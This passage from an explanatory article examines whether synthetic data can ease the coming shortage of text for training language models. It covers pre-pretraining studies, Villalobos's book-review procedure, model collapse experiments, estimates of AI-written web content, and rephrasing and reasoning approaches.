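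Two studies from 2026 tested an extreme form of transfer. In one, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues trained models first on material such as nested brackets, computer code and the changing patterns of cellular automata (grids whose cells follow a fixed rule), and then on ordinary text. For the same total compute, this never beat training on text alone. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, training on it repeatedly worked better. Using extra compute to train on the artificial patterns did help when text was very scarce, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens.

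Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Using larger models and up to 100 billion tokens of text, they found that a first stage of this kind saved a 3-billion-parameter model at least 21 billion tokens. Stern and colleagues reply that the other team reports gains on benchmarks without claiming better text prediction, and never varied the models' starting weights. When Stern and colleagues reproduced an earlier result, a gain of 5.4% disappeared once they changed those weights.

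So far this favours Villalobos's low expectations, but it is a weak test of Li's proposal because medical records, unlike strings of brackets, contain facts about the world.

### The book-review procedure

Villalobos gave his fullest account of synthetic data to heise online. He compared producing it to the work of mathematicians, who try several approaches to a problem, discard those that fail and learn from the one that succeeds. For ordinary text, he imagined many copies of a model such as GPT-4 working on a book. Some would review its strengths and weaknesses, others would rate the reviews and pick out the best, and still others would comment on them. The models would then use this feedback to list improvements and write a better version of the book, which could serve as new training text.

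He likened training a model directly on its own output to a student grading his own exam, who at best learns nothing and at worst reinforces his mistakes. He said the book-review procedure was more like experts advancing their field by criticising their own and each other's arguments.

This scheme depends mainly on the selection. If the raters can tell good reviews from bad ones, the surviving text is better than what the model writes on average, and the next model can learn from it. But the raters are copies of the same model as the writers, so they may share the same blind spots. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically, using a simple statistical model that is retrained on its own filtered output. Whether the model improves depends on how much synthetic data there is, how strictly the verifier selects and how biased the verifier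 is.

Villalobos's two examples of success come from fields with firm rules for judging results. AlphaZero became an expert at Go by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determine who won. AlphaGeometry learned from 100 million synthetic examples without any human demonstrations, according to Nature, and geometry has rules for what counts as a proof. No such rules determine whether a book review is fair. In the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether success in mathematics, programming and games would carry over to natural language.

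By 2025 he was making a narrower claim. He told SAP that for code, where a computer can often check the output, synthetic data "is working greatly and will probably continue to do so."

### Model collapse

When heise online's interviewer raised model collapse, Villalobos agreed that models degenerate if developers repeatedly train them on other models' raw output, but he doubted that this would be "a really big obstacle" in practice. He said developers needed to find the right mix of trial and error with built-in self-correction, which would take quite a lot of work.

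Papernot was more worried. He told O'Brien that training on AI-generated text was like photocopying a photocopy: "You lose some of the information." The next month he and his co-authors published the best-known experiments on the subject in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024). They took a language model with 125 million parameters and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a continuation for every passage in the set, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for several generations. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled paragraph on architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

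Rare material goes first. Suppose a fact appears once in every M passages, and each model trains on M passages by its predecessor. Even if the models reproduce every frequency perfectly, the chance that the fact is missing from the next set is

(1 − 1/M)ᴹ ≈ 37%

for any large M. Once it is missing it cannot return, because no later model ever sees it. Original text gives lost facts a way back, which helps to explain the result of a second experiment. When Shumailov and colleagues put a random 10% of the original data into each new training set, performance fell only slightly.

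Developers can also keep all of it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories and had each one write a new set of stories as large as the original. When each new set replaced the previous one, the models got steadily worse. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the models stayed as good or improved. For simple linear models they could also prove the difference. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations n. With accumulation, it stays below a fixed multiple of

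1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

a sum that never exceeds about 1.64, however large n becomes.

Accumulation is closer to real practice, since archives such as Common Crawl still hold text people wrote before ChatGPT. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and concluded that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as developers deleting their old data. They still took the loss of rare material seriously. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "collapse", for which Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in use. Some researchers apply the term to any rise in error, and others only to error that grows without limit.

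The evidence supports Villalobos's doubt about the catastrophic version. But the simplest protection in these experiments was to keep the human text. He did not mention this to heise, although the 2024 paper does.

### AI-written text on the web

Developers also train on AI-written text unintentionally, because they collect it with the rest of the web. In the second part of his interview with heise online, Villalobos said that OpenAI's models were producing about 36 trillion words a year, which would be only a small percentage of the text online even if all of it ended up there. By his team's estimates, that is about 9% of the indexed web, or 1.5% of the whole web including closed platforms. He added that the share might become more significant in a few years.

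*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, a share that had risen by about eight percentage points a year since the start of 2025. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, but on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT came out. Differences in method may explain some of the gap, since Pew counted the pages that one detection program flagged, while Visokay's team used two programs and corrected for their errors. Both teams counted pages, so AI's share of the words could be quite different.

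Villalobos also told heise online that developers clean web data before training. They cannot reliably recognise AI-written text, he said, but they can recognise repetitive text, so they would remove spam and could still use good AI writing. Filtering out repetition is a reasonable way to remove spam, but it is unlikely to prevent model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition explained their results by penalising the models for repeating themselves, and the models did even worse.

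Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but on only 11.6% of pages on the most central ones. Developers who favour established sources should therefore pick up less of it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) makes some theoretical progress. It looks for the exact condition under which a model avoids collapse when nobody separates real data from generated data, but only for fitting a bell curve, which is very different from training a language model.

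### Rephrased text and training with limited data

Developers already use a simpler kind of synthetic text on a large scale, which they make by having a model rewrite existing web pages. The synthetic text for Arcee's models included about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages and about 0.8 trillion tokens of code, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, to find out when synthetic text helps. Large training runs on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than runs on web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no faster than web text. Newly invented "textbooks" did worse on their own, and showed some of the patterns that theories of model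 collapse predict. A generator with 70 billion parameters produced no better training text than one with 8 billion. These results support Villalobos's view that synthetic text can be useful outside mathematics and code if it is mixed with plenty of human text. They provide little evidence about the book-review procedure, because the team tested only a single round of generation and no mutual criticism.

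Two Stanford studies measured how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text when compute is plentiful. Both used 200 million tokens of web text.

- In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues combined several models and used much stronger safeguards against memorising the training text. They estimated that these methods could match the standard recipe, which already included repeated passes, with 5.17 times less data.
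- In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues added 32 rephrased versions of each document, which was worth 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting AI-written explanations between the parts of each document raised this to 1.8 times.

If training sets double every year, a factor of 5.17 delays a shortage by about 2.4 years and a factor of 1.8 by about ten months. Even if the two gains multiplied in full, the delay would be a little over three years, about the same as from the tenfold increase in text that Villalobos described to Nature. The gains may also shrink at larger scales, since 200 million tokens is less than a millionth of the effective stock. The model that wrote the rephrased versions had also been trained on far more text than that, so information from that text may have contributed to the result.

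*It's All Training* (2026) goes further, describing small models trained only on synthetic text, with no web text. They had the best factual accuracy for their size and used 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than their competitors. But the synthetic text came from a limited set of source material. When asked about people and things outside that material, one of the models declined to answer in 67% of cases, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on the web. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but the missing facts still have to come from another source.

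### Models that think and act

In the Nature feature, Jones reports that Villalobos expected all the substitutes to help, even specialised data. He singled out models that can both "think by themselves" and interact with the real world as "probably going to be pushing the frontier". He similarly told heise online that more general AI might require models that learn from real work, for example through their own experiments.

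The part of this forecast about thinking was already partly true. OpenAI had released o1, a model that relied more on reinforcement learning and spent more time on each answer. Andy Zou, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that models might already have been trained on enough text and now needed more time to reason. Longpre agreed that o1 opened a new, though expensive, way to scale.

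That half has held up well, as the gain from GPT-4o to o3 shows. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers follows the same principle as AlphaZero. It is the book-review procedure with a reliable judge, and it is much harder to apply where no such judge exists.

Interaction with the real world has produced fewer results. Villalobos and colleagues thought that models would probably need to learn from such interaction, through messages from users, sensory observations and the results of experiments, to surpass human knowledge of the world. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, placed more emphasis on sensory data. He calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through sight as a language model gets from its training text, and said that training on language alone would never produce human-level AI.

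*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) helps to explain why Villalobos's forecast needs both halves. In its experiments, models that started from random weights and trained only on data from self-play still became better at predicting natural text, because they had picked up general patterns that are useful for any kind of prediction. A model can practise reasoning on problems it makes up, but no amount of self-play can teach it facts about a particular world, such as the date of a battle or the side effects of a new drug. It has to get those from people or from observation.
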